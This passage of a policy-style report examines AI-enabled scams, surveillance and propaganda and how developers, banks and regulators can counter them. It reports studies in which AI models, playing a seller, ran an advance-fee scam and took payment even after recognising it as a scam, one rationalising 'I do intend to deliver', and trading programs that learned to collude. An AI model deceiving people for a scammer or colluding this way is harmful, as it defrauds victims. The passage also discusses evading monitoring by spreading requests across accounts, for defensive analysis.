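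The trading programs colluded in two ways. When prices were easy to interpret, they punished a rival that seemed to be trading too heavily. When prices were noisy, each program learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid heavy trading, and then traded heavily too rarely to correct that mistake. More intelligent programs might correct it but also become better at punishing rivals, so it is unclear whether collusion would increase overall.

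Both studies used simple programs in stable markets, and in the first study the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Real markets change and include many competitors. However, there is some evidence from outside finance. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two or three German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only when all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software.

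Collusion between programs counts as misuse here only if someone intends it, as when a company chooses programs because it expects them to collude. That intent would be hard to prove because there may be no message or meeting to find. In 2025, the Bank of England raised a related concern that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

### Why taking money is easier than keeping it

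Theft brings lasting profit only if the money gets beyond the reach of banks, courts and police before they act. A simple model adds time to the earlier example of the gang that could not move all the money it could steal:

money kept = the smaller of (amount stolen) and (amount moved out of reach per hour × hours before a freeze)

If thieves steal $100 million, can move $2 million an hour out of reach, and have ten hours before the bank reacts, they keep $20 million. They could double that by finding twice as many usable accounts or hiding the theft for twice as long. If the bank reacted in five hours, it could limit the loss to $10 million.

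Freezing payments often works when victims report quickly. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop payments worth $848 million and stopped $562 million, or 66 per cent. These were cases where the money might still be stopped, so the rate for all fraud is much lower.

Cryptocurrency payments settle within minutes and no central bank can reverse them, but the public record makes them easy to follow. Two months after the Bybit theft, the company's chief executive said that about 69 per cent of the money was still traceable, 28 per cent had "gone dark" and under 4 per cent was frozen. Investigators could therefore trace most of the money but could not recover it.

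Thieves may also have to wait years to spend what they took. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. By the time US authorities seized the remaining 94,000 in 2022, then worth about $3.6 billion, he had moved only around a fifth of what he stole.

| Obstacle | How far superintelligent AI would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Settlement delays | Very little. It could time a theft for a holiday weekend, but could not make a held payment arrive. |
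| Reversals | Somewhat, by making a false payment look genuine until the deadline for reversing it has passed. |
| Tracing | Somewhat. It could plan far more complicated routes, but investigators could use AI to follow them, and blockchain records are permanent. |
| Freezes | A good deal where a person must decide, because the money could move first. Very little where the freeze is automatic. |
| Laundering capacity | A good deal over time, by forging identity papers, running shell companies and recruiting people to lend their accounts. |

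Limited laundering capacity is the obstacle that AI could most plausibly weaken, because much of laundering is paperwork and persuasion. An AI that could open and manage 10,000 accounts in different names would remove the limit that the gang faced in the earlier example. It would still need banks to accept the forged identities, and a bank that discovered how one account had been opened could look for the others.

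Banks are weakening one of the obstacles to fraud by offering instant payments, which arrive within seconds and leave almost no time to notice a fraud, whether or not the thief uses AI. Delaying large payments to new recipients would restore some of that time without affecting most customers.

These obstacles are weakest against a government that steals. North Korea's hackers do not have to fear arrest by their own police, and the government can hold stolen cryptocurrency for years while it looks for buyers. It still needs someone abroad to exchange the cryptocurrency for goods or ordinary currency, and that person can be arrested or cut off from the banking system.

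## What AI developers can prevent

The company whose AI drafts a scammer's messages can sometimes detect the scam weeks before the victim's bank, which may not learn of it until the victim tries to pay. The company can screen conversations, watch accounts for patterns of misuse, verify its customers, restrict access to its most capable models, and train its models to refuse harmful requests.

### Training models to refuse

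A refusal costs the developer almost nothing and does not require anyone to read users' messages. It works best when the purpose is clear from the request. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that about two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

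A refusal can still reduce the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead.

Many harmful requests look more innocent than these. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether ten models would run an ordinary scam by telling them to play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions did not use the word "scam". Each model also played the buyer, in 30 conversations for each of four kinds of buyer, from trusting to guarded.

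| Model | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
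| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Each row covers 120 conversations, including some not shown in which the buyer walked away or the two sides settled nothing. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61 per cent, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Guarded buyers, who wanted to know who the seller was, were the least likely to pay in advance. But Kimi gave 16 of them an invented phone number, and all 16 paid.

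Counting only refusals would miss much of what protected the buyers. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but it usually agreed to payment on delivery, which defeats the scam. Across all ten models, refusals and warnings protected buyers in 196 conversations, and payment on delivery protected them in another 188.

Models acting as sellers recognised the scam in 472 conversations and took the money anyway in 133 of them. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that "I do intend to deliver", although a language model cannot deliver furniture. Squire suggests that models should think more about the other person's risk, not only about whether they themselves are being honest.

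These rates do not predict how many people would pay, because the buyers were models that knew they were in a simulation. A model made more suspicious might also be harder to fool when it plays the buyer, which would make it look safer as a seller than it is. The test is better evidence that models will talk to buyers on a scammer's behalf. But someone who really had furniture to give away might write similar instructions, and a refusal would deny that person help. Payment on delivery seems a better response than refusing, because it protects the buyer whether or not the furniture exists.

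Refusals of surveillance requests are also inconsistent. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT in spring 2026 with 110 requests, on subjects from camera networks to the profiling of activists. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of them (66 per cent).

ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 requests that stated the task plainly and 40 of the 55 that disguised it. The two sets covered different tasks, so the gap does not measure how much the disguise helped. ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, but with 8 of the 18 that concerned disinformation or censorship. In one answer, it declined to help suppress dissidents and then described how a government could combine camera, phone and social media records to identify protest organisers.

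Hussain chose the requests to cover a wide range, so the 66 per cent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps real users spy on people. Only one person judged the answers. Much of the information is probably scattered across other sources, so Hussain expects the help to matter most to people or states with little technical skill.

Stricter refusals would turn away security engineers and journalists who ask about the same technology. Such refusals could also hurt the people they should protect, such as peaceful activists in China. Some American models refused these activists' requests in Liu and colleagues' tests.

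### Screening conversations

Developers also run classifiers, separate software that checks users' requests and the model's replies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), these checks can run before or after the user receives the reply. A check beforehand can block the harm, but a later one can only help the developer act against the account.

Screening is most useful for text that is dangerous by itself, such as malicious code, and much less useful for schemes whose parts are each harmless. The filters that Gressel's team tested flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations as scams. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block deanonymization, which consists of summarising, searching and comparing.

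A polite refusal can also cause software to misjudge a response. Hussain scored the answers with two automated tools, and both rated all four responses that combined a refusal with code as harmless. These ratings are debatable because the code did less than requested, but someone who relied on them would not know that the code was there.

Even a small error rate in a filter affects many honest users. If a service handled 100 million honest conversations a day, a filter that wrongly blocked one in 1,000 would interrupt 100,000 of them. Customers will tell the developer about these mistakes, but a missed scam is likely to come to light only if somebody traces the crime back to the service.

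### Watching accounts for patterns

A fraudster's purpose may become clear only over many requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and fraudsters are twice as likely as other users to make a certain request, such as translating a love letter. One such request doubles the odds of fraud to about 2 in 10,000, which is no reason to ban anyone. If an account shows *n* independent signs of this strength, the odds become:

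odds of fraud ≈ 2ⁿ ÷ 10,000

With 14 signs, the odds are about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent. But real signs overlap, because someone honestly courting a partner abroad may also translate letters, ask about visas and send money. A developer would therefore need more signs, or stronger ones. A fraudster can also spread the requests over 14 accounts, so that each shows only one sign.

Anthropic finds such patterns by combining classifiers with software that summarises large numbers of conversations. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on tips. A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and OpenAI ultimately banned a network in Cambodia that combined romance, investment and gambling scams. The network had also used ChatGPT to keep records of its workers' debts and fines.

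Another Cambodian network OpenAI banned posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. An automated chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, and human workers then joined in to press for payments. Gressel's team had only secondhand reports of automated first contact, which this case documents. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim in a final payment.

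Account monitoring has also produced some of the best evidence that governments use language models for social control. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to debug a tool for detecting human rights protests and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a single Chinese religious affairs intelligence office that replaced many teams of analysts and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

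Anthropic also found that the Chinese government had used Claude to rate people's posts for political sensitivity and to choose targets for "control", which could include coercive questioning. This is much stronger evidence than the press accounts of American visa reviews, but it comes from one company and does not show how often the system chose the wrong people.

Influence campaigns are easier to check because their output is public. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. One clue was that the sites posted nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

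Few real people seem to have read those articles. Of the campaigns Anthropic describes, the ones with the widest real audiences used state broadcasters. OpenAI found a similar pattern in posts that a Russian-linked user had generated with one prompt. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Both findings support the earlier conclusion that propagandists are limited more by how much attention they can get than by how much they can write.

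Monitoring reduces privacy even for users whom nobody suspects, because the developer must keep and analyse private conversations, which a government could later demand. An honest business may also lose its account because its work resembles a fraudster's.

### What threat reports cannot count

The number of accounts a developer bans depends on how much misuse there is and how hard the developer looks for it. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts did not necessarily belong to 832 different people. In a separate case, one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

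Investigators probably catch careless people most often. Some Cambodian scam workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but named their employers in conversation. A skilled secret service would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

Developers also see only part of each operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more of the groups OpenAI banned appeared to be using several AI models. OpenAI took its figures for the Cambodian networks' victims and the money they lost from the scammers' own messages, and could not verify them. Once an influence campaign's material leaves Anthropic's service, Anthropic has to search public sources for it.

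Detection can also be slow. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes seven fake journalists whose articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The campaign lasted at least 15 months, though the dates do not establish when the operators first used ChatGPT.

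Developers could estimate how much they miss by comparing their lists of banned groups:

total groups ≈ (groups found by A × groups found by B) ÷ groups found by both

If one company found 50 fraud groups, another found 40, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200. The companies would have found 80 of them and missed 120. The formula assumes that each company finds groups independently. When companies share tips, more groups appear on both lists, and the estimate is too low.

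### Verifying customers

A ban achieves little if the user can open another account the same day. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but propagandists in both countries got around these rules by disguising their location. Checking identity documents would be a stronger barrier.

Its effect would depend on the user's budget. If an AI account cost the $70 to $100 that scammers often pay for a profile backed by identity papers, 29 accounts would cost about $2,000 to $2,900. That might stop the fake-news producer in Bangladesh, but not a syndicate that takes thousands of dollars a day.

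Verification also fails when criminals steal a real customer's access. Anthropic described hackers who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use an account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The company would have passed an identity check because it was genuine. The signs of such a theft are a sudden change in how the customer uses the service, or a bill the customer cannot explain.

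Identity checks take anonymity away from honest users, which matters most to whistleblowers, victims of abuse and people who oppose their government. They also shut out people who lack acceptable documents. They would not stop a government office that profiles religious believers, because it can prove who it is. It therefore seems sensible to require identification for heavy automated use, where one account can do the most damage, and to let people hold ordinary conversations without giving their names.

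### Restricting the most capable models

A developer can also decide who may use its best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

In November Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

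Such restrictions mainly give defenders time. After the April release, software makers could start repairing flaws before most criminals had a comparable model. But a small hospital that Anthropic did not select had to wait for others to find the flaws in its software. An honest security engineer who uses Fable may also get a weaker answer than the model could have given.

Restricted release can fail if an approved user abuses the model, if someone steals access, or if a competitor trains a cheaper model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models up to August 2026, apart from one case of illicit distillation. That is encouraging, but Fable had been on general release for less than three months, and Anthropic may have missed other cases.

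Sending risky requests to a weaker model is better suited to preventing hacking than scams or surveillance. The scammers, propagandists and officials in Anthropic's report used the company's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were good enough for their purposes. A developer can redirect a request about breaking into a network, but it would be much harder to redirect every request for a kind message or a summary. If a superintelligent system were dangerously persuasive, its developer might have to restrict the whole system.

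### Models beyond the developer's reach

A developer cannot monitor or restrict the use of an open-weight model on someone else's computer, and anyone with some technical skill can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. The Chinese police campaigns that OpenAI uncovered used Chinese open-weight models on local machines, along with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Retraining may not be necessary. In Squire's test, five open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Nemotron and Qwen) obtained payment in 81 per cent of conversations. But Squire reached them through hosting companies, which can monitor accounts just as a developer can. Many criminals would use a host because the hardware needed to run a large model is expensive. Open-weight models are therefore hardest to supervise when a government or a rich syndicate runs them on its own hardware.

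Open-weight models also limit how long a restricted release can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. If these models still lag by as much as the AI Security Institute measured in 2025, hacking skills that appeared in April 2026 would be available in them by February 2027.

Misuse can also come from inside the developer. Staff may have access to versions of a model without safeguards, and the people who investigate suspicious accounts work for the executives who might misuse the model. A company that can search conversations for scammers could also search them for its critics. Stix and colleagues point out that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Outsiders may therefore not know what a model can do when the misuse begins.

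Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers let independent teams check models for hidden loyalties, disclose how they use their computing power, and share advanced capabilities with several independent bodies. Developers could also record all internal use of their models and require two people from different departments to approve any work done without safeguards. These records would help only if they went to someone the chief executive could not dismiss. Contracts that limit military use are similarly weak if nobody outside the company and the government can check how the model is used.

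### The case for openness

Open-weight models help defenders too. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its software without sending patient records to another company or applying for special access. Researchers can test the same model repeatedly and inspect how it works. Hussain, by contrast, could not find out which version of ChatGPT had answered the requests.

Publishing a model also protects against concentrated control, because no company or government can take it away from everyone who has a copy. People who can remove the model's refusals can also remove any political censorship built into it. Wide access helps rival groups keep each other in check, as Davidson and colleagues accept.

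The protection is incomplete, because a ministry can afford to run thousands of copies for every one a dissident runs. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer can still publish a closed model later.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet, because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The advance in hacking during 2026 has strengthened the case for delaying the release of such models. A delay of a few months could let software makers fix many flaws before criminals everywhere can search for them.

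The case for delay is much weaker for scams and political profiling. Existing open-weight models can already write friendly messages and summarise people's posts, so holding back a slightly better one would probably prevent little harm. The best compromise may be to give defenders early access to models with new hacking abilities and publish the weights later. This would work only if developers in several countries waited. American rules alone would not be enough, since four of the five open-weight models most willing to run Squire's scam came from China.

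## What banks, platforms and individuals can prevent

The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop a fraudster who runs it at home, but the fraudster still has to contact victims through a platform or telephone company and collect the money through somebody's account. Either step gives someone a chance to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the messages.

| Stage | Defence | How fraudsters adapt |
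|---|---|---|
| First contact | Platforms remove scam adverts and fake accounts | Steal or rent accounts that have passed the checks |
| First contact | Telephone companies verify callers and senders | Register real numbers, or move to messaging apps |
| Persuasion | The victim calls back on a known number | Invent a person instead of imitating a real one |
| Signing in | The bank uses a method that resists phishing | Persuade the customer to make the payment |
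| Payment | The bank checks the recipient's name | Explain the mismatch away |
| Payment | The bank holds the payment | Coach the victim, or split the sum |
| Cash-out | The receiving bank freezes the account | Move the money on within minutes |

### Adverts, accounts and caller numbers

According to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, two thirds of UK authorised payment scams in 2025 began online, but they caused only a little over 30 per cent of the losses. The average online case therefore cost about a fifth as much as the average case that began elsewhere, so platforms could prevent a larger share of the scams than of the losses.

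The simplest measure is to make advertisers prove who they are. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-made endorsements by public figures. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easy to report many adverts at once, and exchange warnings with banks. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, Meta could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

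Singapore already has rules for large platforms. Its latest codes, which platforms must follow by the end of January 2027, require social media companies to verify advertisers and allow financial adverts only from licensed firms. Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026) reports that scam cases on the services under Singapore's rules fell by about 37 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This is encouraging, although some scammers may have moved to other services.

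Telephone fraud often relies on a false caller number. Draft Australian codes, summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, would require the phone company where a call starts to block it unless the customer has the right to use the number. US phone companies already attach a digital signature to many calls for a similar purpose. But a valid number does not prove that the person speaking is its owner. Police in Portugal say takeovers of WhatsApp accounts have nearly tripled since September 2026 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The thieves use these accounts to ask the owners' relatives for money, so the requests come from the right number.

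### Spotting fakes

People are poor at recognising deepfakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies and found that people judged correctly about 56 per cent of the time overall and 62 per cent of the time for audio, when guessing would give 50. In an experiment by Mai and colleagues (2023), 529 listeners identified 73 per cent of fake speech clips, and practice helped only slightly.

Recognising a particular person's voice is no easier. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings. When a pair contained a real speaker and a clone of that speaker's voice, listeners thought they were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. These experiments used older voice generators, and the listeners knew that some clips might be fake, so a frightened grandparent on a bad phone line in 2026 will probably do worse.

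Deepfake detection software works well on fakes like those it was trained on, but much worse on others. Chandra and colleagues (2025) ran leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, and the detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on earlier test sets. Commercial products did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Fraudsters can also test a fake against any detector they can obtain and send only the versions that pass.

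Cloned voices are also very rare in ordinary phone calls. If 100 calls in a million use one, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine calls would raise more than 550 false alarms for every clone it caught. People would soon ignore it. A bank could use the detector more sensibly on the few calls that ask for a large transfer to a new account.

Labels that record where media came from avoid the guesswork of detecting fakes. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Anyone can check whether the signature is valid and whether the file has changed since. This helps a newspaper verify a photograph, but it is much less useful against fraud.

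- A missing label proves nothing, because most genuine recordings have none and a fraudster can remove one by recording the screen.
- Platforms often discard or hide the record. The Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight of them in October 2025, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial, in a description they had to open.
- The signature is only as reliable as the device. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image that it had not taken.
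- An ordinary phone call produces no file to label.

### Checking through a separate channel

A victim needs to know who is asking for money, but detectors and labels can only help show whether a recording is artificial. A human impostor can use a natural voice, and an honest relative may have an AI assistant place the call. Hanging up and contacting the supposed caller another way is more reliable. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) advises using a telephone number or app that the person already trusts. In Britain, customers can dial 159 to reach most large banks.

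A shared secret can also expose an impersonator. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. An AI with access to the two men's messages might have answered correctly, so a phrase agreed in person would be safer.

A call-back to a known number stays just as reliable when AI imitations improve, because the imitation doesn't affect who answers. Fraudsters may instead take over the real person's phone number, or break into a company's records and replace a supplier's number before the finance department looks it up. They can also give the victim a reason not to call, such as a broken phone or a secret police investigation. Companies can reduce this last risk by refusing to make exceptions, even for the chief executive.

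Public advice may help. UK losses to impersonation scams fell by 14 per cent in the first half of 2025, and UK Finance, the banks' trade association, attributes the fall partly to education campaigns.

But a call-back protects only against someone impersonating a real person. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer invents the friend, so calling the number on the victim's phone reaches the scammer. A victim who is still willing to check the investment can search the financial regulator's register, which may show that the platform has no licence.

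### Signing in without a password to steal

A case before the EU's highest court shows how phishing can get around a password. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. It led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. One-time codes might not have protected her, because a fake site can pass a code to the real bank within seconds.

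With a passkey, a bank customer has no password or code to give away. The customer's phone holds a private key, and the bank holds a matching public key. At each sign-in, the bank sends a random number, and the phone signs it together with the address of the website that asked. A fake site has a different address, so the phone either has no key for it or produces a signature that the bank rejects. In a 2019 Google study, codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks, while security keys, which work on the same principle as passkeys, stopped all of them.

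Criminals can still get around a passkey. They might persuade the bank's staff that they are a customer who has lost a phone, or infect a customer's computer and take over the session after the customer signs in. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found could also matter, because passkeys depend on digital signatures.

The easiest way around technical barriers is to persuade the customer to make the payment. Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK losses to unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, fell by 5 per cent in 2025 to £703 million, while losses to authorised scams rose by 19 per cent to £576 million. This is consistent with stronger technical barriers pushing criminals towards persuasion, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

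### Name checks

Before sending a transfer, a bank can ask the receiving bank whether the account number belongs to the named payee. This check is good at exposing forged invoices because the thief's account is unlikely to be in the supplier's name. The largest UK banks have offered it since 2020, and euro-area banks have had to offer it since October 2025.

Fraudsters may prepare the victim for a name-mismatch warning by saying that the account belongs to a solicitor. They may also avoid the warning by giving the real name of the person whose account they have borrowed, or by having the victim send money to the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. The names match in both cases. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, new EU rules would make banks refuse a payment when the name and account number disagree. This would block the payment in the solicitor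 story but not in the other two cases.

### What a payment hold is worth

Holding a suspicious payment gives the bank time to investigate and the victim time to think. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay these payments by up to 72 extra hours. Specialist staff also phone the customer to try what some in the industry call "breaking the spell", which means interrupting the scammer's influence.

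Choosing which payments to hold is difficult. If 1,000 of 1 million payments are scams averaging £2,000, a detector that catches 80 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest payments will flag 800 scams and 4,995 honest payments. About 14 per cent of its alerts will be correct. If each wrongful hold costs £5, the bank can save up to £1.6 million for about £25,000. If half the victims insist on paying, the saving is still £800,000.

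Scams are rarer than this in practice. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, puts losses to authorised scams at £116 for every £1 million sent through the country's main instant payment system. If the million payments averaged £800, they would total £800 million and include £92,800 of scam losses, or about 46 scams of £2,000 each.

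| | Simple example | At the UK's rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 800 | 37 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 14% | 0.7% |
| Saving if every flagged victim stops | £1.6 million | £74,000 |
| Saving if half insist on paying | £800,000 | £37,000 |
| Cost of wrongful holds | £25,000 | £25,000 |

At the UK's rate, holds still save slightly more than they cost. If a wrongful hold cost £15 instead of £5, the saving would disappear, and £5 understates the cost to someone who misses a rent payment because of a hold. But the £116 counts only money that got past the banks' existing checks, so the last column is closer to the value of an extra round of holds than of all holds. A bank can also do better than this detector by concentrating on large payments to new recipients.

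The savings from holding payments depend heavily on how many victims insist on paying anyway. At the UK's rate, the holds would cost more than they saved if over two thirds of victims went ahead, and a more persuasive AI could plausibly push the share that high by rehearsing the bank's questions with victims. Banks could respond by imposing a delay that customers cannot waive. The scammer would then have to keep the victim convinced for another day or more, during which a relative might hear about the payment.

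Under the EU's new rules, customers will be able to set their own spending limits, and a request by app or phone to raise one will take effect after four hours by default. Switching off the delay will be subject to the same wait.

Fraudsters also break up payments to look less suspicious, asking for several small sums instead of one large one. Frontier Economics found some evidence that the number of transactions per scam has risen. A bank can catch split payments by adding up what a customer sends to new recipients over a week.

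Banks can warn likely scam victims before they make another payment. In Singapore, police and banks sent more than 3,300 text messages to over 2,700 likely victims. CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026) puts the amount saved at over S$46 million, or roughly S$17,000 a person. That figure must depend on a guess about how much these people would otherwise have lost.

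### Freezing the receiving account

Once the money arrives, the receiving bank is best placed to detect the fraud. It may see that a new account with no wages or household bills has received £2,000, and that the account holder is trying to send it on three minutes later. The bank can block that transfer however convincing the scammer was.

Speed is the main problem. In the first year of the current rules, UK banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims, and got back some or all of the money in 28 per cent of cases. Thieves often move the money to a second account at another bank, where the payment appears to come from an ordinary customer, not a victim.

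Banks could trace stolen money faster by sharing data while the money is moving, but Frontier Economics found that this kind of sharing has been slow to develop. It helps little until most banks take part, and small banks may pay more to join than they expect to gain. Some criminals also use long-standing accounts bought from real people, which look more normal than new ones. If banks respond by freezing accounts more readily, more customers who have done nothing wrong will lose access to their wages.

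### Who bears the loss

Most of these defences cost money and annoy customers, so a bank's willingness to use them depends partly on who covers the losses from fraud. The law in many countries treats a payment made by a thief differently from one the victim was tricked into making.

When a thief makes a payment from a customer's account, the bank usually has to refund it. In a Polish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a bank must do so at once, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25*, 2026). The bank can later sue to get the money back, but it has to prove the negligence. US law generally limits a consumer's loss to $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or login was stolen. The limit is higher for consumers who report the theft later.

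The rules differ much more when the victim sends the money.

| | Who bears the loss when the victim was tricked into paying | Status in December 2026 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024; consultation on changes due this month | Scam losses about 21% lower in the first year |
| Australia | Banks, telephone companies and platforms that failed in their duties; automatic refunds proposed for losses under A$3,000 | Law passed in 2025; most duties start on 31 March 2027 | None yet |
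| European Union | The bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank; otherwise usually the victim | Parliament's final vote due on 14 December; applies 21 months after entry into force | None yet |
| United States | Usually the victim | No general federal duty to refund; bills before Congress | None to measure |

The UK rule covers consumers, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are common in investment scams. A company that lost millions to a faked video call would not be covered either.

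The EU rule is narrower still. A bank will have to refund a customer within 15 business days, or explain its refusal, if someone posed as the bank, but not if they posed as a relative, police officer or investment adviser. Even if the rules take effect in January 2027, refunds will not begin until about October 2028.

Australia's framework spreads responsibility more widely. Companies that break their duties face penalties of up to A$50 million. Under a refund plan that was still a proposal in May 2026, they would also normally split a victim's loss equally. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from the regulator responsible for banks, describes the detailed codes as still in development. Because the duties have not begun, they cannot explain why Australians' scam losses rose to A$2.18 billion in 2025, or why losses remained well below the 2022 peak of A$3.1 billion.

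A US House committee advanced bills in June 2026 that would give banks more freedom to act against payment fraud. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports a dispute over whether federal standards should replace state standards.

### Did the UK's rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses through the main instant payment system are £73 million a year lower than in 2023, and that the share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The regulator's better-known figure of 88 per cent leaves out claims that do not qualify. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the estimated net benefit is £17 million to £29 million a year.

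Yet the 19 per cent rise in authorised scam losses occurred in the same country over almost the same period. Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were for scams that began before the rule. The delay also weakens the favourable estimate, which covers only scams that victims reported within six months and so provides little evidence about the slowest and most expensive ones.

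The rule applied to every bank at once, leaving no comparison group, so Frontier Economics relies on differences between banks. Among those it studied, the five that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. This fits the incentive the rule created, because receiving banks had previously borne little of the cost. However, banks with unusually high rates in one year would tend to improve in the next anyway. The interviews are more persuasive evidence of the rule's effect. One firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included holds.

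Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the whole £39 million increase was displacement, losses fell by only £34 million overall, less than the banks spent. This comparison is pessimistic because it assumes that fraud would not otherwise have grown, although AI was becoming cheaper throughout, and it leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

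### Do refunds make customers careless?

Banks have long objected that people who expect a refund will take less care. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) asks for rules that make Australia "a less, not more attractive target". Gilbert + Tobin call this the "honeypot" risk and note that the proposed automatic refund has no exception for gross negligence. The refund could also tempt two friends to stage a scam and share the money.

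The UK evidence so far gives this objection little support. Banks there can refuse a refund to a customer who was grossly careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected 3 per cent of claims on this ground in the first 18 months, and that the share fell to 2 per cent in early 2026. They rejected only 0.2 per cent of claims because the customer had invented the scam.

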